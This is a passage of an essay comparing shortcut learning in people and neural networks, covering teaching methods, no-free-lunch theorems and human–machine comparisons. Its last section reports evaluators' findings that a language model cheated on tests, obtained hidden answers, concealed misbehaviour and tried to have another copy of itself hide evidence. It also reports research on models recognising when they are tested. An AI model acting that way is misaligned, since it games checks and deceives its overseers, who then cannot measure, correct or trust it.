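The resemblance also has more than one possible explanation. Believable statements are more common in the text that models learn from, so a model could assign a higher probability to a believable conclusion whether or not it follows from the premises. The text also contains people's bad arguments, so a model could learn the bias by imitating them.

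## Which teaching methods reduce reliance on surface features

Comparing teaching methods is another way to test whether people and networks rely on surface features for the same reason. If they do, a method that reduces this reliance in one should reduce it in the other, and in the same way. A method that works on only one of them suggests that the causes differ, though a method that works on both wouldn't prove that the cause is the same.

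### Comparing two examples

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested ways to help people apply a story to a different-looking problem, such as the radiation puzzle. Asking people to summarise the story, stating its principle or drawing a diagram of it helped little. It helped much more to give them a second story with the same principle, such as one in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at it all at once.

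Students wrote down how the two stories were alike before they saw the puzzle. A good description had to include the idea of convergence. Chi and VanLehn report that 91% of students who wrote a good description solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 30% of those who wrote a poor one. Better problem solvers may also write better descriptions, so this gap doesn't show how much the comparison itself helped.

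Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing two stories from the effect of reading them. All 77 students read and summarised two stories, and about half also described the similarities between them.

| Stories and task | Students | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
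| Two relevant stories, compared | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant and one irrelevant story, compared | 19 | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant and one irrelevant story, not compared | 20 | 25% | 30% |

Once given a hint, students who hadn't compared their two relevant stories did as well as those who had. They could already apply the solution, so comparison mainly helped students notice that the stories were relevant.

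This benefit almost disappeared in a second experiment, in which students filled in a psychology questionnaire for half an hour between the stories and the puzzle. Of those who had compared the stories, 11% solved the puzzle unprompted, against 10% of the others. Needham and Begg (1991) mention a similar failure when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. Even after comparing the stories, people apparently still relied partly on surface features, since they needed the setting to remind them of the stories.

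Catrambone and Holyoak got participants to solve the puzzle without prompting after a week, but this took three stories, detailed questions about them, and a rewording of the puzzle to emphasise something it shared with the stories.

Comparing unsolved problems can also help. In a later version, students read only the general's story, then compared the radiation puzzle with a second unsolved problem, knowing that one strategy would solve both. The solution was found by 54% of them, compared with 15% of students who had the puzzle without the second problem. Remembering the story doesn't explain all of these successes, because about 30% of students who compared the two problems without reading any story also found the solution.

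Comparison helps with practical skills too. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices, who did much better after comparing two cases than after studying them separately. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. In *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories*, Cummins studied how students form categories of algebra problems, and her results also favour comparison.

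Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Rattley found in *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training* that several other kinds of brief training with examples also promoted transfer in negotiation.

The nearest method for networks is to train on pairs that differ only in the relevant feature. Take the linear unit that learned the stars and moons with weights of 0.8 on position and 0.2 on shape, at learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1. Now show it a star and a moon in a corner that used to mean "star". Its output is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for the star, which is correct, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the moon, which should be −1. The errors are 0 and −1.6. If the unit updates once for the pair, the changes are

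Δw_position = 0.4 × (−1.6) × 1 = −0.64

Δw_shape = 0.1 × (−1.6) × (−1) = +0.16

After one pair, the position weight is 0.16 and the shape weight is 0.36, so shape is now the stronger cue. With more such pairs, the position weight falls towards 0 and the shape weight rises towards 1.

Gick and Holyoak's pairs instead had the same structure and different surfaces. The equivalent here is two stars in different corners. They produce exactly the same changes in this unit as before, because the errors are again 0 and 1.6 in size and position is again misleading.

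But the unit computes an error for each picture separately and adds up the results, so having both pictures in the training data is enough, even though the unit never compares them. Reading both stories wasn't enough for the students. The two remedies use similar examples, but the human one works largely by helping people recall what they already know, and the network one by changing which feature determines the answer.

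Real networks also benefit from such pairs. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. A network trained on the original reviews scored 79% on new unedited reviews but 56% on edited ones. Networks trained on both kinds did well on both. Nitish Joshi and He He later found that the benefit is limited because editors tend to change only some of the words that matter, so a network can learn those and ignore the rest.

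Half a pair can do harm, as it did when Dasgupta and colleagues added negative reviews containing the word "film" without matching positive ones.

### Mixed practice and broken correlations

In many textbooks, every problem on a page needs the same method, so students can choose the right method without reading each problem carefully. Reusing the method from the previous problem is a shortcut that works on such a page but not on an exam that mixes problem types.

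Mixing problem types during practice can reduce reliance on surface features. In 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one solid at a time got 89% right during practice but 20% a week later. Those who practised the solids in mixed order got 60% right during practice and 63% a week later. Rohrer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes. On a surprise test a month after the last practice, the mixed group scored 61% and the other group 38%. Mixed practice also spreads out the problems of each type, so part of the gain may come from better memory rather than better choice of method.

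Networks rarely need this remedy because engineers normally shuffle the training examples. Shuffling prevents a network from using the order of examples to predict the answer, but it doesn't remove cues within each example. For instance, every star in a shuffled set of images can still be in the top right or bottom left, so a network can use position to identify stars.

The designer has to deal with those cues by changing which answers they appear with. Zech and colleagues did this when they made pneumonia equally common in both hospital systems, which largely closed the gap with Indiana. In 1996, Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer took a very similar approach with students, who studied worked statistics problems that called for different tests. For one group, each test had its own kind of story. For the other, every kind of story appeared with every test, so students couldn't use the story to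 choose the test. The second group was more likely to sort new problems by the test they required.

This is the closest parallel between teaching people and training networks, because the same change to the examples shifted both kinds of learner in the same direction. The change may also work partly by drawing on what the learner has already learned. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on the celebrity photographs and retrained only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from under 50% to almost 90%. The earlier layers had evidently learned enough about hair colour, but the last layer had made poor use of it, much as people who had memorised the general's story often failed to use it without a hint.

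However, people don't always switch cues when a different one becomes more reliable. Malhotra and colleagues' participants mostly kept relying on shape even when another feature predicted the answer better. Varying the examples can only help learners who can pick up the alternative cue. With networks, the usual difficulty is that the designer has to know which correlation to break. The fix may also fail to carry over to other data, as when the retrained network lost its preference for shape in a new task.

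### Explaining

In 1989, Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The four who later solved 82% of the problems had explained far more of the steps to themselves than the four who solved 46%. But good students might explain more because they already understand more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment. They asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about the circulatory system and had 10 others read the text twice. The students who explained the text improved by 32 percentage points, and those who read it twice improved by 22.

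The evidence for transfer to different-looking problems is less consistent. Gentner and colleagues make this point about intensive study of single examples in general, which they contrast with comparing examples.

The closest network experiment is in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021). The paper used rewards to train networks to move around a simulated room with four objects and pick the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. The other features came in matching pairs, so a network had to take all the objects into account.

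During training, a program described the task-relevant properties of whichever object an agent was facing and, after each choice, explained why it was right or wrong. The agents had to predict these sentences as an extra output. They were not told how to use the sentences and did not need them in the test. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations stayed near chance in a three-dimensional room. In a simpler two-dimensional room, they learned to use position and colour but generally not shape or texture.

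In another version, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could earn the reward by using any of the three. In the test, a different object was the odd one out for each feature. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature followed that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had not distinguished between the three.

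Predicting explanations probably helps by avoiding cue competition. Predicting the word "square" creates a separate error that only shape can reduce, so the network keeps learning about shape even when colour already predicts the reward. The agents did worse when Lampinen and colleagues supplied the explanations as input instead of making the agents predict them. This result resembles Chi and VanLehn's view that people learn more from producing an explanation than from reading one.

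But the students in 1994 had to come up with their own explanations, whereas the agents learned to reproduce correct ones that named the feature the researchers wanted them to use. A network trained this way gets more information about the intended rule than one trained on rewards alone. The agents' training is closer to learning from a teacher's corrections than to self-explanation. Explanations that named the wrong feature would presumably have taught the agents to use that feature just as well.

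Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, propose that explaining things to themselves leads people to look for a unifying pattern. If so, explaining should help learning when the pattern is sound and hurt it when the pattern isn't. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

In the experiment, 240 people tried to learn which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise the answers by colour. Most vehicles also fitted a pattern in which one category suited cold climates and the other suited warm ones. After each answer, half the participants explained why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the others said whatever they were thinking. Everyone continued until they classified all ten correctly or had gone through the set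 15 times.

When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did not reliably change how quickly people learned. When two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of the others. The explainers knew more than the others about the climate features and less about the colours.

In a second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining again led to more errors when the patterns were misleading, mainly on the exceptions, and the effect remained in the fifth and last round. The comparison group expected to explain the answers later, so the expectation alone can't account for the result.

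In the vehicle task, colour was a surface feature but also the only reliable cue. Learners who gave explanations relied on colour less and looked for something more like deep structure, which was the wrong approach for this task. A teaching method can therefore reduce reliance on surface features without bringing learners closer to the intended rule.

Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues adapted this task for language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025). The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the averages were 2.3 and 6.4.

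This is a closer match for human self-explanation than the odd-one-out agents are, because the models produced their own reasoning and it hurt their performance in the same situation. But the cause may differ somewhat. A language model can look back at earlier labels in its prompt, so it can memorise ten vehicles much more easily than a person can, and reasoning can lower its performance further. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising when a pattern doesn't hold.

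### Telling learners what to look for

Teaching learners a principle seems to require examples that show what it refers to. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, verbal statements and diagrams of the principle didn't help when people had only one story to go with them, but were very helpful when people had two. Catrambone and Holyoak cite studies in statistics and algebra in which teaching abstract rules together with examples produced a good deal of unprompted transfer.

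Chi and VanLehn propose teaching students how the surface features of a problem combine. In their example, a 5-kilogram cart rolls from rest down a frictionless ramp and reaches the bottom at 2 metres per second, and the student has to find the height of the ramp. Novices can already pick out the relevant words, so the teacher would have them combine the mass, speed and height at the top of the ramp, and again at the bottom.

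At the bottom, the height is zero and the energy is ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 joules. At the top, the speed is zero and the energy is 5 × 9.8 × h = 49h joules. The student then has to notice that the two amounts are equal, which gives a height of about 20 centimetres. These steps don't depend on the word "ramp" and would also work for a ball dropped from a window.

A study by Daniel Schwartz and colleagues provides related evidence against simply giving students a rule. Eighth-graders worked on how crowded different companies' buses were with clowns. One group received the formula for density and applied it. The other had to invent a measure of crowdedness by comparing the buses, and understood density much better in later problems. Chi and VanLehn predict that inventing would work even better with a hint to consider how the number of clowns relates to the size of the bus.

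Telling people which feature matters can also fail because they can't use that feature, as with the single coloured patch in Malhotra and colleagues' last experiment.

Instructing a language model takes only a sentence. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that models made fewer mistakes when the prompt told them they could ignore irrelevant information. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a similar test using pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Changing only the prompt moved vision-language models' shape bias between 49% and 72%, still well below the human level.

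These instructions don't teach the model anything, in the sense that its weights stay the same and the effect disappears when the instruction is removed. They can only make the model use a feature it already represents, and whoever writes them has to know which cue to warn against. They are therefore closer to the hint in the radiation experiments than to Chi and VanLehn's lesson, because the hint gave people no new information about armies or rays.

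## Whether every learner with limited examples takes shortcuts

Most remedies that work on networks add something the original examples lacked, such as pictures in which two cues disagree. This fits a general argument for the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcut learning is ubiquitous. Many rules always fit a limited set of examples, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts, which may not be the one the teacher or designer intended. Counting the possible rules establishes that many fit the examples, but whether learners adopt an unintended one depends on what the learners are like.

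### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the counting with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight.

Suppose someone has tasted four of eight kinds. The two hot, bright kinds were tasty, and the two cold, dull kinds were not. Each of the other four could be tasty or not, so 2⁴ = 16 labellings fit what the person has tasted. Four of these are easy to put into words.

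| Rule that fits the four tasted kinds | Hot, dull, smelly | Hot, dull, no smell | Cold, bright, smelly | Cold, bright, no smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty if hot | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tasty if bright | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tasty if both hot and bright | no | no | no | no |
| Tasty if either hot or bright | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The other 12 are odder, such as "tasty if hot, unless it is also dull and smelly". Each untasted kind is tasty in exactly half of the 16 labellings, so a learner that considered all 16 equally likely would have no reason to prefer either answer, even after four correct examples.

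The computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that any learner without a bias towards some rules over others can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

A bias can also exclude rules altogether. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out that a learner can't acquire a concept it can't describe. A learner limited to rules about one feature could never learn that oatmeal is tasty only when it is hot and bright. They suggest letting a learner extend its own descriptive language, so its bias needn't be permanent.

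### Green and grue

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same problem arises even for generalisations that seem beyond doubt. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* gives a version of his example in which an object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before now.

If a thousand emeralds have all been green, it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. But they fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well, where "grue" means green if examined before now and blue otherwise. By that rule, the next new emerald will be blue.

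Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on one's vocabulary. Suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise. To this person, "green" would be the complicated word, because they would have to mention time to define it. The preference for "green" may well be sound, but it must come from something other than the observed emeralds.

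### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the counting argument into a theorem about learning methods. Roughly, for any two methods, each does better than the other on unseen items in equally many possible problems. Researchers call this and related results no-free-lunch theorems.

The oatmeal shows why. Whatever answers a learner gives for the four untasted kinds, some labellings agree with it more than others.

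| Answers that are right, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the 16 labellings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Sensible and perverse learners both average two out of four. One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, in which a researcher compares several methods on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Keeping the one that does worst works equally well on average.

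This equality depends on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. In the oatmeal example, this means assuming that a coin toss decides whether each untasted kind is tasty, so the tasted kinds give no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who describe this as a universe in which learning is impossible, which is why all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert did not claim that all methods do equally well in practice, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that he never justified the equal weights.

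Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't require averaging over problems. For any method that relies only on the data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. This rules out a perfect learner, but it doesn't imply that all learners are equally good. They also mention Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences, in which for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too.

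A method's success therefore depends on whether its bias suits the problems it is used on. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert applied this to back-propagation, the usual way of calculating how to change a network's weights. He argued that anyone who uses back-propagation on real problems is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

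### Logic and evidence

The claim that every learner takes shortcuts could mean that, for any learner, some set of examples would mislead it. This is true by logic for any learner that commits to answers, because whatever it predicts about the untasted bowls, the opposite could be true of each one. If the learner goes by temperature, the opposite labelling is the colour rule, which is ordinary. For other learners, the opposite may be a rule that nobody would ever intend or encounter. So any learner could go wrong, but the logic doesn't show how often real examples mislead one.

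The counting applies to a person's hunches as well as a network's outputs, but the theorems cover only methods that fully determine a conclusion from the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this restriction may exclude everyday human reasoning.

Li and colleagues prove that if some feature always determines the correct label, any model that is right some of the time, but not always, has a shortcut feature. They conclude that existing models almost inevitably risk shortcut learning. But their definition of a feature is so broad that a model's own pattern of answers can count as one, so the theorem is really about errors in general. For example, a model that misclassified a random 1% of pictures could have a "shortcut" without relying on any recognisable cue.

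Learners may generally prefer simple or salient cues. No counting argument can establish this, because a learner that always chose the most complicated rule is just as possible. But the bug experiments provide some evidence for it, since both people and networks started with the simple rule.

This claim can easily become circular, however. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". They compare this to speakers shortening "airplane" to "plane", and point out that what is easy to say depends on the speech organs and past experience as well as on word length. If the easiest solution is defined as whichever one the network learns, the claim could never be false. To test it, researchers need a separate measure of ease, such as how quickly a learner picks up each cue when it is the only one available.

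The strength of the preference also depends on how a network is trained. When Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, using fewer images for each weight update reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the labels. Because the preference changes this much with the training procedure, the shortage of examples alone can't explain it.

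People do not always prefer surface features. Gentner notes that people typically judge AA to be more similar to BB than to AC, even though AA and AC share a letter. People give more weight to the relation "both letters are the same". That relation is simple, so the example counts against a general preference for surface features but not against a preference for simple rules.

Finally, the claim could mean that different learners prefer the same cues. The evidence so far is mostly against this. For example, size was the easiest feature for Qiu and Leong's network and the hardest for the children. Every learner could still take shortcuts, but if the shortcuts differed, knowing which one a network takes would not tell us which one a person would take.

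### Few examples and unvaried examples

More examples don't solve the problem if they only repeat earlier ones, although the phrase "limited examples" suggests that they would. Someone who eats the same four kinds of oatmeal every day for a year still has 16 labellings to choose from.

The stars and moons are an even clearer case. If shape, size and position each have two possible values, there are eight kinds of picture, but the training set contained only large stars in the "star" corners and small moons in the "moon" corners. The other six kinds can be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways that all fit the training data, whether the network is trained on ten pictures or ten million.

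The number of examples matters if the cues sometimes disagree. Suppose they disagree in one picture out of 100. A random set of 100 pictures has about a 37% chance of including none of these, but a set of 500 has less than a 1% chance. If the cues never disagree, no number of pictures will help. Green and grue are the extreme case, because everything anyone has observed was observed before now.

Dasgupta and colleagues used training sets of the same size that differed only in which combinations of features they included. Yet the film-review network did well on the missing combination after training on one set and very badly after the others. Variety can therefore have a large effect even when the number of examples is fixed.

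Larger datasets often have the same gaps as smaller ones. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. They argue that making datasets several orders of magnitude larger doesn't remove these opportunities for shortcuts.

Varied examples don't always prevent shortcuts either. The celebrity photographs included some blond men, but too few to keep a standard network from doing badly on them. Participants in the bug experiments eventually saw all eight bugs with their labels, yet many still classified them by their wings alone. A bias towards simple rules can lead a learner to the wrong rule even when the examples rule it out.

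### Keeping several rules in play

The argument for universality also assumes that a learner has to settle on a single rule. A Bayesian learner instead gives each candidate rule a probability, updates the probabilities as examples arrive, and averages the rules' predictions.

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested whether people do something similar. Eight people saw one or more numbers that fitted an unknown concept, such as "odd numbers", and rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to fit it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, rating 8 slightly above 9 and 17 slightly above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible.

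In Tenenbaum's model, the probability of a rule h after n examples that all fit it is proportional to

p(h) / |h|ⁿ

where p(h) is the rule's probability beforehand and |h| is how many numbers fit it. Small sets gain because a number picked at random from a small set is more likely to be any particular member. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. If both rules start out equally probable, the single example 16 favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The model therefore hedges at first and commits itself later.

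The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings, compared with 47% for a version that always chose the smallest rule that fitted the examples. Average ratings could look cautious even if each person had settled on a different rule. But when the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, all eight people's ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, so at least in that case individuals seem to have hedged.

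A Bayesian learner could handle the stars and moons without taking a shortcut. If it starts with equal probability on the shape, size and position rules, the training pictures never change these probabilities, because all three rules get every label right. When a large star appears in a "moon" corner, shape and size indicate a star and position indicates a moon, so the learner puts the chance of a star at two-thirds. It could decline to answer unless it was at least 90% sure.

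The learner could also ask for the label of that picture, since two well-chosen pictures can identify the rule when ten million ordinary ones could not. If the answer is "moon", the rule must be position. If the answer is "star", the rule is either shape or size, and asking about a small star will show which.

Wolpert's 1996 paper covers both kinds of learner, under the names "punting" and "membership queries". A learner that asks questions still needs a bias. If all 64 labellings were equally likely, each answer would give the label for only the kind of picture asked about, and the learner would have to ask about all six missing kinds. Two questions are enough only because the learner started with three rules, one of which was right.

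Tenenbaum's model depends on its list of rules in the same way. The list has 5,083 rules and leaves out ones that seem psychologically implausible, such as "powers of two except 4 and 32". Only four numbers fit that rule, and all four are among the examples. If Tenenbaum had included it and given it the same starting probability as "powers of two", the formula would have made it about five times as probable as "powers of two" after the examples.

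Whether caution helps also depends on the scoring. Wolpert (1995) notes that his result holds when answers are scored as right or wrong, but that some methods have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error. Let 1 stand for tasty and 0 for not tasty. Across the 16 labellings, a learner that always answers 0 or 1 is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A learner that answers ½ for every untasted bowl has a squared error of 0.25 each time. Most exams and benchmarks count only right answers, so they give no credit for this kind of caution.

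Ambiguous examples don't force a learner to take a shortcut, although many learners do settle on one feature. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, most people learned a single feature even when two were equally reliable.

### Whose rule counts

Whether a learned rule is a shortcut depends on which rule someone intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention a tool that Amazon developed to identify strong job applicants, which was trained on past human decisions and favored men. Removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, still indicated gender.

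The tool's use of gender was a shortcut if its designers intended it to find the best candidates. If they instead intended it to predict whom the company's recruiters would have chosen, and those recruiters had favoured men, then using gender was part of predicting correctly. The tool would be unfair in either case.

Formal definitions can also depend on the designer's intent. Li and colleagues start from a "ground truth" that gives every possible input its correct label. Tasting a bowl of oatmeal provides its label, but the correct label for a star in a "moon" corner depends on what the designer wants the network to sort by.

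Dasgupta and colleagues also find that how a learner should generalise depends on the application. Applying one rule everywhere works well for new combinations of familiar features, but badly when rare cases are genuine exceptions. A learner that relies on similarity to earlier examples may do better in those cases.

Whether every learner takes shortcuts therefore depends on what the learners are for as well as on the learners themselves. Which cue a network uses and which pictures it will label "star" are facts about the network, but whether that cue is a shortcut also depends on the designer's purpose. The same network with the same weights can be taking a shortcut for one designer and not for another.

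This also affects how people compare with networks, because people design the tasks and usually intend rules that people find natural. If the designer of the stars and moons task had intended position to be the rule, the network would have passed a test with stars in "moon" corners, and most people would probably have failed it.

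## Where the comparison between people and networks misleads

People and networks bring different experience to a task and often work under different conditions, so the comparison is unequal even when both are given the same examples, as in the bug experiment.

### Experience before the first example

The number of examples a person and a network each need to learn a task is a misleading measure of how efficiently they learn, because it leaves out what each had learned beforehand. If a person needs 20 examples and a network needs 20,000, the person is not necessarily a thousand times more efficient.

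Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much earlier experience helps in a simple computer game. The player has to get a robot to a princess by climbing ladders and avoiding fire, but nobody explains this. Forty people finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and took about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning program with no earlier experience took about 4 million actions on either version. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did on the first version but only about 600 times as many on the second, although the game worked the same way.

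The new textures didn't slow the program down, but that doesn't show that it ignored surface features. It learned each version from scratch, so it was never tested on textures that differed from those it had trained on. To find out whether it relied on the textures, researchers would have to train it on one version and test it on the other.

Dubey and colleagues then built a larger game in which players had to fetch a key, open a door and avoid enemies and spikes. They recruited 120 people for each version.

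| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
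| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | about 20 | 40 |

People relied heavily on surface features. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. The version with misleading pictures, where enemies looked like coins and spikes looked like ice cream, was harder than the one with no pictures, much as a misleading story was worse than a neutral one for people solving algebra problems. The players' rules about keys and coins would count as shortcuts in the misleading version, but they work in most games.

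Experience may not explain all of the human advantage, since people still needed far fewer actions than the program when the textures were unfamiliar. But even in the hardest version in the table, players still knew a lot that helped them, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Nobody can remove all of a person's experience, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage would remain without it.

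The examples a person learns from are also hard to count. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, considers an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes. At ten to twelve images per second, the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain may then replay them during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one.

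That figure is probably too generous for some purposes. Thousands of views of one toy can teach an infant to recognise it from any angle, but they teach little about which other objects belong to the same category. They are like ten million pictures of stars all in the same corners. Buckner acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which parts of human experience to count. His point is stronger for tasks such as learning a new handwritten character from one example, because adults have already spent years reading and writing.

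The same mistake can favour language models. If a model solves a puzzle after three examples but its training text included thousands of similar puzzles, it did not learn the task from those three examples alone. Gemini 3, for instance, had learned ARC's colour code before it was shown the first grid.

### What the learner is told

A person asked "Is this a star or a moon?" already knows that shape is likely to matter. The stars-and-moons network received only pictures and labels, so its failure to use shape doesn't mean it missed something obvious. A fairer test would give people pictures labelled A and B without mentioning stars or moons. Some might then sort them by position.

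Misunderstandings about the task can also produce differences between people and networks that are unrelated to ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests this may be why networks show some visual illusions but not others. Suppose two lines are equally long, but one looks longer. A person reporting how the lines look will correctly say that they differ, while a network trained to report their measured lengths will correctly say that they are equal.

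Better instructions don't always close the gap between people and networks. Malhotra and colleagues' participants couldn't learn from a single coloured patch even when told to use it. So when only one of the two has received instructions, that may or may not be why they differ.

Even when people and language models get the same instructions, a difference in how they answer can affect the comparison. In *GAIN* (2026), which tests decisions about whether to follow a norm, the instructions were identical, and the only difference was that people chose an option with a switch while models had to write their choice in a set format. Claude's score on ConceptARC rose after Beger and colleagues accepted other answer formats.

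### Knowing that it is a test

A student who takes a surface approach to learning may know that memorising a chapter isn't the same as understanding it, and may memorise it anyway because the exam rewards it. Rote answers therefore don't show that the student is unaware of the difference. A network can learn a shortcut without any such knowledge. Nothing in the stars-and-moons network's training represented a test or a teacher, so it would be wrong to infer from its success that it was trying to cheat.

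People also exploit badly designed rewards. Buckner describes players of the game *Fallout 4* who spent 12 hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few points. Observers usually conclude that the game's designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players misunderstood the game. Buckner thinks we should judge networks that exploit their rewards the same way.

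The contrast between the knowing student and the unknowing network is now weaker for some language models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

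In documentation quoted by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. For this model, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it broke them.

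| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. The first assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, although it might have solved some of them honestly. The last assumes that it would have solved them all. A model that cheats may still have the skill, just as a student who copies an answer might have been able to work it out.

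The cheating rate also doesn't measure how often the model knew it was breaking the rules, because METR defines cheating by what a model does. Other evidence is more direct. METR saw the model reason about the test environment and reported that it sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Concealment is better evidence of awareness than exploitation is, although a model could also learn to conceal things only because training rewarded it.

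METR says prompts and the wording of tasks can affect cheating rates, so this rate may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Language models can often recognise tests, too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 would be guessing), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

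A model's judgment of whether a transcript comes from real use can depend on surface features. In one comparison, six models rated how much transcripts resembled real use. Every transcript came from real use, and various models had helped to write them. All six raters gave the highest ratings to those written by Claude Opus 4.5. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, mainly because the models' styles differed.

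These results show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or behave differently because of them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite some evidence on both questions. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs on one kind of safety test. In the experiments they cite, changing the internal activity linked to recognising tests changed how models behaved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested.

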